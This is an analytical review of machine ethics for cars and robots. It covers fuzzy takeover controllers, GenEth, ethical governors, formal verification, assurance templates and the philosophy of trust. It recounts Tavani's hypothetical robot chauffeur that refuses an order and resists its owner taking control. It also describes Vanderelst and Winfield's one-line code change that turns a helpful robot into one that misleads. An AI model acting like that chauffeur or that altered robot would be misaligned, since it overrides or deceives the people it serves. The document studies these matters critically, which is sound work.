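The final score is also a poor measure of how dangerous the situation is. Slowing from 75 to 50 mph cuts the strength of the takeover rule from 0.875 to 0.25, but the final score falls only from 6.47 to 6.44, because cutting the curve lower flattens it but hardly moves its balance point. At 40 mph the takeover rule stops firing and the score drops abruptly to 5.5. Outside a small zone in which both rules fire, Narayanan's settings produce only scores of about 4.7, 5.5 and 6.4 to 6.5. The controller therefore behaves much like a three-position switch, although Narayanan presents fuzzy logic as a way to produce a spectrum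 of ethical outputs.

### What the simulation found

Narayanan ran the controller for ten units of simulated time. The speed signal went through one full cycle between 0 and 100 mph, the lane signal through two cycles and the distance signal through four. The run produced 308 samples:

| Verdict | Samples | Share | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to take over | 227 | 73.7% | 4.69 |
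| Grey | 20 | 6.5% | 5.50 |
| Takeover favoured | 61 | 19.8% | 6.48 |

These shares do not measure how often a car would take control in traffic, because the signals followed a fixed pattern instead of recorded driving. They are also shares of samples, not of simulated time. The software sampled more often when the model was changing quickly, which may partly explain why the grey state makes up so little of the total.

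He then gave the samples to a program that learns rules by grouping similar examples. It learned that takeover is virtuous when the distance reading is between 5 and 10, the lane reading is between about 8 and 10, and the speed is above 66 mph. The rule also gives ranges for the two reasoners' scores. This rule and the rules for the other two verdicts together classified all 308 samples correctly, and they did equally well on samples held back during training.

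The learned rule sets a minimum speed of 66 mph, so read literally it would not apply to the opening scene, where the driver is travelling at 50 mph. Yet the controller that generated the samples favours takeover at 50 mph if distance and lane risk are both high. The 66 mph minimum seems to be an accident of the simulation, in which the two were high together only at certain speeds. Narayanan says the rule's upper limits reflect only the largest values in the sample and can be ignored. The same reasoning applies to the minimum speed.

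A small neural network was less accurate on the grey samples. In one test it classified all the non-grey samples correctly but only 5 of the 20 grey ones, and it labelled 9 of the grey ones as favouring takeover. In a real car, this kind of error would give the controller a reason to override the driver when there was no verdict.

### Which reasoner has more influence

Narayanan also examined which reasoner had more influence on the final score, and got conflicting results from two analyses. A cluster analysis, which measured how closely the scores matched, put the final score nearer to the right/wrong reasoner (a distance of 104.47) than to the good/bad one (137.93). A regression, which estimates how the final score changes with each variable when the others stay fixed, gave the good/bad score a weight of 0.67 and the right/wrong score a weight of 0.22. Narayanan suggests, based on the cluster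 analysis, that this controller leans towards duty. He adds that a robot helping to nurse older people might need settings that give more weight to autonomy.

A labelling error may explain the disagreement. When only the takeover rule fires, the published settings give right/wrong scores between about 7.0 and 7.7, and good/bad scores between about 6.0 and 6.9. The learned takeover rule swaps these ranges, with good/bad scores from 7.03 to 7.73 and right/wrong from 6.04 to 6.97. The learned rule against takeover has the same swap. If the regression used the same labels, its larger weight belongs to the right/wrong reasoner, and the two analyses agree.

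The answer would matter more if the reasoners were based on different factors. Narayanan writes that their settings differ, but his table gives them identical risk curves for all three inputs, apart from what looks like a typing error. The reasoners differ only in the curves that convert a rule's strength into a score.

### What the controller does not measure

The controller does not measure the driver's autonomy. The good/bad reasoner is meant to represent it, but its only inputs are distance, lane position and speed. It would give the same verdict for a drunk driver and a sober driver deliberately leaving her lane to avoid debris if their three readings matched. The controller also has no information about whether the driver agreed to the system, whether she has started to correct the drift or whether the car could do better. It addresses only one of the conditions that justify a takeover,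 the likelihood of serious harm, and it does so roughly.

This makes it a borderline case of an ethics-aware controller. It has explicit rules about what is right and good, and changing them could change its verdict. But if an engineer renamed "good" and "bad" as "urgent" and "not urgent", every calculation would stay the same, and the controller would look like an ordinary collision-warning system.

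The same gap affects handing control back. Narayanan suggests adapting the learned rule against takeover, so that returning control becomes ethical when the readings move from another state into the low-risk one. The adapted rule doesn't check whether the driver is awake. It also leaves the grey state unresolved. Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, proposes a future level of automation at which machines return control to humans in cases of moral indecision. Suppose the car takes control at 75 mph, steers back to the centre of its lane and is still too close to the vehicle ahead. The lane reading is now low, so the final score falls to 5.5. If the car treated that score as indecision, it would hand back control just when a rear-end collision was imminent.

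Narayanan also makes a larger claim, that the system can avoid human bias. He worries that machines trained on human data absorb human prejudices, so he has the controller generate its own training data. But his own rules and settings determined the verdict on every sample. A program trained on those verdicts can at best rediscover his choices, and it would have learned different rules if he had set the risk thresholds differently. He acknowledges that humans must supply the initial principles and settings, but argues that this limited role minimises the danger of bias. His method does keep the human choices few and visible, so a critic can find the one she disagrees with. Bias in a large set of human judgements can be much harder to locate.

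He also describes the principles as minimal and uncontroversial. That is fair for the takeover rules, because few people would object to a car taking control when every reading shows high risk, or leaving the driver alone when every reading shows low risk. The moral disagreements concern the cases in between, which the rules mostly don't cover.

The principles become more controversial when he adapts the design to a dilemma. A child is crossing the road, the car cannot stop in time, and swerving onto the pavement would almost certainly kill an adult. The adapted controller considers the risk of death from going straight, the risk from swerving, and the age of the pedestrian ahead. Under one of its rules, evasive action is good if that pedestrian is young. Many people would reject a rule that makes protection depend on age. The controller also has no input for the age of the person on the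 pavement, so it would treat a child there the same as an adult.

Narayanan used the median score of the dilemma simulation's 26 samples, 6.02, as the dividing line between going straight and swerving. A median splits the samples roughly in half whatever their moral merits, so it cannot show that swerving was right in any of them.

Neither simulation included a driver, other traffic or a moving car that responded to the controller's decisions, and there was no road test. The results show that a computer can do this kind of reasoning and that a person can trace each step. They provide no evidence that the takeovers would prevent crashes or respect drivers better than ordinary safety systems do.

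### Learning from cases that ethicists agree on

Designers can also start from moral judgements about particular cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues distinguish top-down designs, which apply a theory, from bottom-up designs, which learn, and hybrids of the two. Narayanan writes general rules first and derives narrower ones from them. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that instead generalises from cases in which ethicists have decided what should happen.

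GenEth's driving example covers a driver who is speeding, leaving her lane or about to hit something. The program describes each possible action by how well it satisfies five duties: preventing a collision, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Each duty gets a number, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program then subtracts the less ethical action's numbers from those of the more ethical one.

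Suppose, for example, that a driver keeps weaving in and out of her lane on an empty road. Taking control scores +1 for staying in the lane and −1 for autonomy. Leaving her in control scores −1 and +1. The ethicist judges that the car should take control, so the differences are +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy. The six training cases were as follows:

| Case | Preferred action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Imminent harm |
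|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver weaves in and out of her lane on an empty road | Take over | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take over | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
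| Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

For each case, the program also creates a mirror image in which the wrong action is preferred. It starts with a principle that covers every case, then raises the minimum differences until the principle covers none of the mirror images. If this excludes a case that should be covered, the program adds an alternative clause for it. The technique, inductive logic programming, produces a readable principle that fits all the training cases.

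The learned principle has five clauses, and an action needs to satisfy only one to count as preferable. Taking control is preferable if it is at least one degree better at staying in the lane, preventing a collision or preventing imminent harm. It is also preferable if it improves compliance with the speed limit without increasing imminent harm by more than one degree. Because of that condition, the car should not stop a driver who is speeding to hospital. The fifth clause applies only to leaving the driver in control, which it can favour provided this isn't much worse for staying in the lane, obeying the speed limit or preventing imminent harm.

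GenEth could therefore be applied to the situation that Narayanan's rules don't cover. If taking control would greatly reduce the imminent harm to people in the car ahead, the principle favours takeover even if the driver is centred in her lane. GenEth also represents autonomy as a separate duty, which Narayanan's controller does not.

In the driving cases, taking control always scores −1 for autonomy and leaving the driver in control always scores +1, whether she is avoiding an obstacle or driving dangerously. Under the learned principle, the driver keeps control unless other duties override her autonomy, but her autonomy has no greater weight when she is alert and competent. Narayanan criticises earlier learning methods for using binary features that cannot capture such changes. This criticism is wrong about GenEth's method, which allows degrees and widened the scales for collision and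 harm to fit the hay-bale case, but it does apply to how Anderson and Anderson scored autonomy in these examples.

The principle can also favour both taking control and leaving the driver alone in the same situation. If a driver leaves her lane to avoid debris, one clause favours steering her back because that does better at staying in the lane, while another favours leaving her alone because that does better at preventing a collision. None of the training cases contains this conflict, so the training did not establish which duty should prevail. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and they expect more cases to refine the principle.

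### Testing agreement with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by asking whether ethicists would choose the same actions as the program. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

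One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without the ethicist's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, which the program already fitted. Only two of the eight driving questions were new: a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit, and a driver braking for a hay bale with no mention of a vehicle behind. The ten answers to these are very little evidence of how the takeover principle would handle unfamiliar situations.

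Agreement among ethicists also leaves out the people the car would override. Drivers, passengers and pedestrians might value autonomy differently, and five ethicists cannot speak for them. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, but a car that leaves the driver in control in those cases is still making a decision.

The test also supplied the facts in words, whereas a car would have to work out for itself that a driver has no good reason for speeding or that a vehicle behind cannot stop. GenEth shows how to reason once someone has scored the duties. Narayanan's controller starts from simulated sensor readings but has no measure of several morally important facts. A working system would need both sensor input and a fuller description of what is at stake.

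### Connecting ethics to the controls

An ethics component's judgment, even a good one, has no effect unless it can influence the car's steering or brakes. Narayanan describes three ways to connect the component to the system that drives the car.

With no coupling, the ethics component only evaluates what the car does. Engineers could compare its verdicts with the car's actions afterwards to look for takeovers that seem unjustified. This is the safest way to test an unproven design, because a mistaken verdict cannot cause a crash. But this alone does not make the car an ethics-aware controller, because the moral reasoning never influences its choices.

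Parallel coupling combines the outputs of the ethics component and the control system. Narayanan doesn't specify how to combine them, though the outcome in difficult cases would depend on the method. If the control system's output is hard braking and the ethics component's output is against taking control, averaging the two might produce gentle braking that neither prevents the crash nor leaves the driver in charge. Giving one component priority avoids that compromise, but the priority rule then determines the answer to the moral question of whether to take control.

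With serial coupling, the control system proposes an action and the ethics component must approve it before the car acts. Researchers have proposed similar components, called ethical governors, for other robots. This arrangement gives the ethics component the most power but also makes its failures the most dangerous. A slow decision could use up the time needed to brake, and a wrong one could block an action that would save someone.

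Narayanan suggests that all machines capable of harming people might one day have to carry an ethics component, connected in parallel or in series. Under his current rules, a car that needed the component's prior approval would get no clear answer when its control system requested permission to brake for a vehicle dangerously close ahead while the driver was centred in her lane. If designers treated the lack of a clear answer as a refusal, the car would not brake, but if they treated it as permission, the ethics component would not limit takeovers in roughly half of all possible combinations of readings.

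## Whether the controller's ethical reasoning can be checked

An ethics component that must approve every use of the brakes is one more part that can fail. But its moral rules can be written in a form that engineers, regulators and drivers can read and examine. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, argue that being able to examine the reasoning matters more for ethics than for most software. People put up with a satnav that picks an odd route without explanation, but they are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and cannot explain why.

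Readable rules give people more reason to trust a controller only if someone can check that the software follows the rules, that the rules are good, that the software has accurate information about the situation, and that nobody has altered the software since the check.

### Ethical governors

An ethical governor is a component that checks each action the rest of the system proposes and blocks any that break its rules. Dennis and Fisher credit the first one to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed it for autonomous weapons. When the weapon's software proposed lethal force, the governor put the facts of the situation into logical form and compared them with prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed any action that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. If an action passed, the governor searched for the weapon, targeting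 pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage.

Arkin's group assumed that the weapon could identify targets accurately, and their case studies supplied the identifications in advance. A governor with perfect rules would still approve an attack on an ambulance if the sensors misidentified it as a military truck.

A recent governor for robot arms uses a small language model, DistilBERT, in place of written rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained the model on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The model reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

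risk = 0.6 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − probability of the likelier class) + 0.2 × (variance of the two probabilities)

If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The model has only two classes, safe and unsafe, so the second and third terms, which are meant to allow for uncertainty, depend entirely on *p*. The total always rises when *p* rises, so any threshold on the score has the same effect as some threshold on *p*, and the governor is in practice a text classifier with a cut-off.

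The classifier made many mistakes on the validation examples, which appear to be descriptions held back from the same collection:

| | Judged acceptable | Judged unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable descriptions | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable descriptions | 419 | 866 |

The governor was right about 73% of the time. It missed 33% of the unacceptable descriptions and wrongly flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe it as a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter would stop too many tasks rather than too few. The governor's error on the training examples fell almost to zero while its error on the validation examples roughly tripled, which suggests that it was memorising examples.

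False alarms are as much of a problem here as in takeovers. Suppose one task in 1,000 is unacceptable and the error rates stay the same on a real arm. In 100,000 tasks, the governor would stop about 67 of the 100 unacceptable ones and about 21,600 acceptable ones, so only about one stop in 320 would be justified.

The governor also evaluates only the wording of a task, so it treats "Hand the knife to the person at the bench" the same way whether that person is reaching for the knife or has turned away. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut rely on other components to sense physical hazards, and they tested the arm only in simulation. They report that potentially harmful tasks consistently triggered the safe position, but they don't say how many tasks they tried.

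### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification written in logic. One common method, model checking, searches every possible run of the system for violations of the specification, whereas ordinary testing examines only some runs.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, used this approach for uncrewed aircraft, and Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, set out one of the cases again. An aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its software ranks four principles from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft and do not damage property. Each possible landing site has a label showing which principle it would violate:

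| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Empty field | None |

The software chooses plans with the fewest and least serious violations. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field.

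The proof applies to the program that makes the choice. Model checkers often examine a simplified description of a system, which may differ from the real code. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) that their tool instead checks every possible execution of the actual program. But the tool does not check the cameras, the flight controls or the software that labels the sites. Fisher says in workshop slides that this kind of verification covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

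Suppose the aircraft's camera misses the people in a field, so the field is labelled "none". The aircraft lands there and injures someone, but the proof is still correct, because the program followed its ranking. If an engineer reversed the ranking by mistake, so that property mattered more than people, a model checker could also prove that the program follows it.

The intended ranking also has a gap. It treats the road and the field with power lines as equally bad because both violate the same principle. But Dennis and Fisher mention that other aircraft might be on the ground in that field, and those aircraft could have people inside.

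Charisi, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that the software depends on outside components to supply the labels. Dennis and Fisher (2018) call this part of the problem under-explored, since most case studies use very simple methods or provide the labels themselves. They add that a machine can use simulation to predict collisions, but that simulation is a poor way to establish risks to someone's free will and autonomy. This is a serious problem for takeovers, because a car might estimate quite well how likely a lane correction is to prevent a crash and still have no way to measure how much the correction wrongs the driver.

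Proof also becomes harder as the ethical component becomes more complex. One of Winfield's robots chose actions by adding up weighted scores, and the researchers had to replace the scores with logical comparisons before they could verify it, so their proof applies to the rewritten version. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves more generally that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it obeys a given non-trivial set of rules. Researchers can still check particular programs with few options, such as the landing software. But Dennis and Fisher think formal verification may not currently be possible for systems that learn their ethics entirely from data, so those systems would have to be tested instead. The robot-arm governor's language model is one such system.

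Recent work extends these methods to other systems. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Ghosh and Smith classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check its behaviour as circumstances change. The paper also proposes applying such checks throughout an AI system's development. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) combines fuzzy rules with Petri nets, which are mathematical diagrams of a system's states and the transitions between them. A systematic check for missing rules would have revealed the combinations of readings that Narayanan's controller does not cover.

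### A house that would not evacuate

Because of a mistake in their own work, Dennis and Fisher disagree with designers who argue that the people affected by a machine can settle whether its explicit rules are right by reading and approving them.

A smart home was programmed to follow the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. Roughly, an action with good and bad results is acceptable if the bad result is neither intended nor the means to the good one, and if the good outweighs the bad. The home could turn on the lights, try to evacuate people, do both or do neither. Having the lights on scored −1 because it used resources, and having people safe scored +10.

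If a fire breaks out at night, the home should obviously turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, which scores +9 in total. The software ruled this out because it applied the principle exactly as written. The principle forbids using anything with a negative score as the means to a good result, and people needed the lights, which had a negative score, to see their way out.

Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this, although they were experts and the example was only a few lines long. In the simplified version they published, the lights also break another condition, which they don't discuss, because "lights on" is an intended result with a negative score. The researchers who built the system could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a side effect of the lights being on, so that having the lights on is no longer bad in itself.

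They also recommend that designers choose scenarios in which the right action is clear, such as evacuating during a fire at any hour, and verify that the system takes it. A carmaker could check that its controller never steers an alert driver into debris. These checks can find bad rules as well as bad code, but only in situations that somebody has thought of.

### Changing one line of code

Even good rules that have passed every check protect people only while they remain unchanged. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed that such rules are easy to change. They placed two humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was which, and the other was an assistant that did.

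About once a second, the assistant considered five options: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option and gave each robot a score, which was higher the further that robot finished from the wrong button. A single line of code determined how the assistant used these scores:

| Version | Value of an option | What the assistant did |
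|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed out the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones, because a machine that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Their experiment supports the claim that the code is easy to change, but it doesn't show that real people would be easy to mislead, because the robot playing the human always followed the assistant's pointing.

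Machines without explicit ethics have this problem too. Automatic emergency braking predicts collisions, so someone who reversed a comparison in its code could make a car brake only when the road was clear. Explicit ethics adds to the danger mainly when it requires the machine to have more information about people's wishes, fears and weaknesses.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical safeguard in which a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers, so they call for legislation. The server could catch tampering with an approved robot, but it would not stop a manufacturer from building one that never contacts the server. A car that lost its connection and shut down on a motorway could also create a new hazard, though checking before each journey would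 avoid this. Formal proofs need similar protection, because a proof about one version of a program does not apply to a version with a different line of code.

### The dispute over moral machines

These difficulties raise the question of whether anyone should build machines that reason about morality. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual reasons for building them, such as preventing harm and earning public trust, are not good enough. They placed the burden of proof on the builders and opposed further commercial development until someone meets it. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that there are strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly.

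Much of the disagreement is about whether ordinary safety engineering can do the same job as ethical reasoning. Emergency lane-keeping suggests it often can, because its designers decided in advance when the car should intervene. But Dennis and Fisher point out that as machines enter less predictable settings, designers find it harder to work out beforehand what would be ethical in every situation. The machine may then have to decide for itself.

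To resolve the dispute, researchers would need to know how often explicit moral reasoning gives better or worse answers than a good safety rule. No deployed system provides that evidence. The smart home case shows that moral reasoning can make things worse, since an ordinary fire alarm would at least have told people to leave.

Public trust is a weak reason to build these machines, because people might trust a car that its maker calls "ethical" without knowing whether the car's reasoning is sound. Explicit rules are a better reason for trust if outsiders can inspect them and test the results.

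Some authors would not let a machine act autonomously when people cannot agree on the right action. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who report this view, object that the restriction would give up benefits such as the prevention of crashes that autonomous cars could offer, and would do nothing to encourage people to resolve the disagreement. The restriction is more practical for a car that takes over from its driver than for one that replaces her, because the first can usually leave her in control if people disagree about overriding her.

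### Extending a safety case to ethics

Formal proofs and scenario tests each examine part of a system. An ethics assurance argument tries to justify the use of the whole system, in the same way that a safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, propose a template called PRAISE. Its main claim is that a system is ethically acceptable for a stated purpose and setting, which they define as meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. They illustrate the template with an imaginary driverless taxi service:

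| Part of the argument | What it must show | Example from the taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The expected benefits reach each group | Passengers travel more easily and residents breathe cleaner air |
| Harm | Developers have identified and managed the risks to each group | Collisions and invasions of privacy |
| Autonomy | The system does not unduly constrain people | The taxi does not make a lone passenger share with drunk strangers at night |
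| Justice | Benefits, risks and constraints fall fairly on different groups | Taxi drivers who lose work receive compensation or retraining |

A principle of transparency supports all four parts, because people need enough information to judge the claims.

The justice argument draws on the other three. It requires that no group bear only risks and that people who bear risks for little benefit be compensated. If pedestrians faced new dangers and gained nothing, the company would have to change the service or offer them something in return. If it could not, Porter and colleagues think it should not deploy the taxis. This requirement covers transfers of risk that a calculation of total harm leaves out.

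Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, focus on how developers make such trade-offs. Their template requires a developer to show that:

- its engineers followed a professional code of ethics
- it specified the vehicle's ethics, and they fit the law and social norms where the vehicle operates
- the design reflects those ethics, and tests confirm it
- it will find and correct any later behaviour that conflicts with them.

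The developer must also write a risk profile, which explains how the design balances one risk against another. More sensitive obstacle detection, for example, makes a car less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to brake for something that isn't there.

Menon and Alexander describe two possible risk profiles, one that reduces every risk by the same amount and one that reduces every risk to the same level. Suppose passengers face a risk of 8 units and pedestrians a risk of 4, and a developer can remove 4 units. Reducing both risks by the same amount would leave passengers at 6 and pedestrians at 2, while reducing them to the same level would leave both at 4, with the whole improvement going to passengers. The total risk is 8 either way, so people could not tell from overall safety figures which profile the developer had chosen. Menon and Alexander argue that developers should tell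 the public about these choices, including any decision to put passengers before pedestrians.

Neither template has yet been shown to work on a real vehicle. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure psychological harm or constraints on autonomy, and Menon and Alexander leave a working case study to future research. Menon and Alexander's template covers only vehicles that do all the driving, and the PRAISE example is a driverless taxi. A similar argument for a takeover system would also need evidence about how often the system overrides competent drivers and how easily they can regain control.

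### Who decides when people disagree about values

PRAISE gives the decision to a group that includes specialists from several fields and the people affected, or representatives they trust. The group goes back and forth between ethical principles, practical facts and its intuitions about the case, adjusting the plan until everyone can accept it. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium and associate it with John Rawls. An independent person, such as an ethicist, helps prevent powerful interests from dominating. A trustworthy regulator may consent on behalf of people who cannot realistically do so themselves, such as pedestrians in a city centre.

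The group might still fail to agree. Porter and colleagues require only that nobody could *reasonably* reject the result, so one objection does not automatically block a system. But someone must judge which objections are reasonable, and the template does not specify who makes the final decision.

Menon and Alexander leave the choice of values to developers, within the law and the norms of the place where the vehicle will operate. That gives developers a great deal of power, and commercial pressure may push them to favour passengers. Menon and Alexander cite research that found potential customers want a car to put its passengers' safety first. Pedestrians have no comparable influence because they aren't buying the car.

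Another approach lets values vary between places or users. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) presents a robot whose "character" people can adjust to suit its surroundings, and demonstrates the idea with a simulated elder-care assistant. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its user's values over time should recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise a warning if the user's preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

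Adjustable values make the most sense when the user bears the consequences. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot that makes sure its owner knows the dangers of smoking and then lets her smoke. A driver's choices, though, affect people who never agreed to them. She could reasonably choose how early her car warns her that she is drifting, but a public authority should limit how much the car may endanger a cyclist to protect its driver.

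## What makes it reasonable to trust a controller

A cyclist cannot inspect a passing car's rules or choose its settings, so she depends on other people to have done both properly. Philosophers disagree about whether this dependence can amount to trust in the car itself. The question matters in practice because the grounds for trusting a person, a company and a machine may differ.

### Goodwill, interest and capability

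The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from reliance on the grounds that only trust can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. For Baier, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

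Baier also points out that people usually trust someone with something in particular. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions, because the parents did not entrust him with the decor. Two of her other examples come close to a machine takeover. If a stranger shoves a woman out of the way of falling masonry, she should be grateful, even if the shove hurts. But if a stranger grabs her from behind in a library to teach her a lesson for her own good, he has done something she did not trust strangers to do, despite his good intentions. A car that steers its driver away from a crash resembles the first stranger, while a car that pulls over to teach its driver a lesson about mild speeding is more like the second.

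In a passage from the political theorist Russell Hardin's book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), reproduced by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, one person trusts another because she thinks he values their continuing relationship and so has an interest in taking her interests seriously. A carmaker that wants repeat customers has this kind of reason to look after drivers, but much less reason to look after a cyclist who will never buy its cars, so the driver and the cyclist could have different grounds for trusting the company. Baier would call part of this reliance. In her example, shoppers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoned food, but they trust him only insofar as they expect him not to want them harmed.

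*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability (overtrust) can lead people to misuse it, and trust that falls short (distrust) can lead them not to use it when they should. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

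Trust can match a system's average performance and still be badly calibrated for particular conditions. Suppose a lane-keeping system corrects 95% of dangerous drifts on clear roads but only 40% on snow, and nine in ten drifts happen on clear roads. Overall, it corrects 89.5% of them. A driver who expects it to correct nine in ten is nearly right on average, but on snow she expects more than twice the actual success rate. Lee and See therefore want trust to be specific, following the capability of each function and changing with conditions.

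### Trust or mere reliance

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that nobody can trust a machine in the full sense. It sorts theories of trust into three kinds. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction that someone will do something. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, add that the trusted party acts out of goodwill. Normative accounts instead add that the trusted party acts on a commitment it ought to honour.

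All these theories require confidence in the trusted party, a belief that it is competent, and vulnerability to what it does. People can meet all three conditions with a machine. But Ryan argues that today's AI systems have no goodwill because they feel nothing, and cannot honour or break a commitment because they cannot be responsible for what they do. That leaves the rational account, which he thinks describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from Potter in which a sexist employer treats women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but few people would say that they trust him.

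Ryan also discusses an imaginary case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, in which Tavani's self-driving car has a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani orders it to drive through a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses, then resists when he tries to take control himself. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no alternative. Ryan agrees that disappointment is the appropriate reaction.

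Ryan's argument depends on the claim that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. Someone who prefers Lee and See's definition can accept everything he says about feelings and responsibility and still speak of trusting machines, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary. But vocabulary can influence where people look for the cause of a harm. If a car steers a driver into debris and she says the car betrayed her, she may overlook the company that chose its sensors. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it, and *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) gives a similar warning.

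One reply to Ryan's argument is that people trust those behind the machine. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes engineers as standing behind the products that people rely on directly. A passenger relies on the brakes and trusts the people who designed and tested them, without needing to know who they are. Lee and See report that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of any particular engineer's ability. Ryan accepts this kind of trust. In his reading of an example from Buechner and Tavani, eBay's users rely on the website but trust the company to deal with fraud.

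This reply works better for commitments than for goodwill. The programmer of a lane-keeping system has never met the driver and may feel nothing about her in particular, but the company has committed to selling her a safe car. The machine's qualities still matter under this reply, because a conscientious team can build a bad controller, so a driver who trusts the team still needs a reason to rely on the product.

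Another reply is to keep using the word "trust" for machines, but in a weaker sense. *Keep Trusting* proposes using "trustworthy AI" to describe the ethically relevant aspects of how people design and use AI systems. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026), which considers robots for work such as search and rescue, divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity is the moral part. In a similar list that Lee and See cite, it means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A machine can do this without caring about anyone, so even trust in this weaker sense can require more of a controller than technical reliability.

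The two replies are compatible, because someone who reasonably trusts a controller relies on the machine to behave acceptably and trusts the people who build, test and approve it to have done their jobs.

### Representing an obligation without having one

Ryan's argument applies even to an ethics-aware controller, whose software represents obligations such as the duty to respect a driver's autonomy. Software can represent an obligation without being under it, as tax software does when it calculates what its user owes. When Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code, their helpful robot started pointing to the wrong button. If a real person had followed its advice, whoever changed the line might have betrayed her, but the robot would not have.

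Even supporters of moral reasoning in machines assign the obligations to people. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) looks ahead to machines that could reflect on their moral behaviour, argue about it and adjust it. She still calls AI systems "basically tools" and wants a clear chain of responsibility that links each decision to users, owners, manufacturers and developers.

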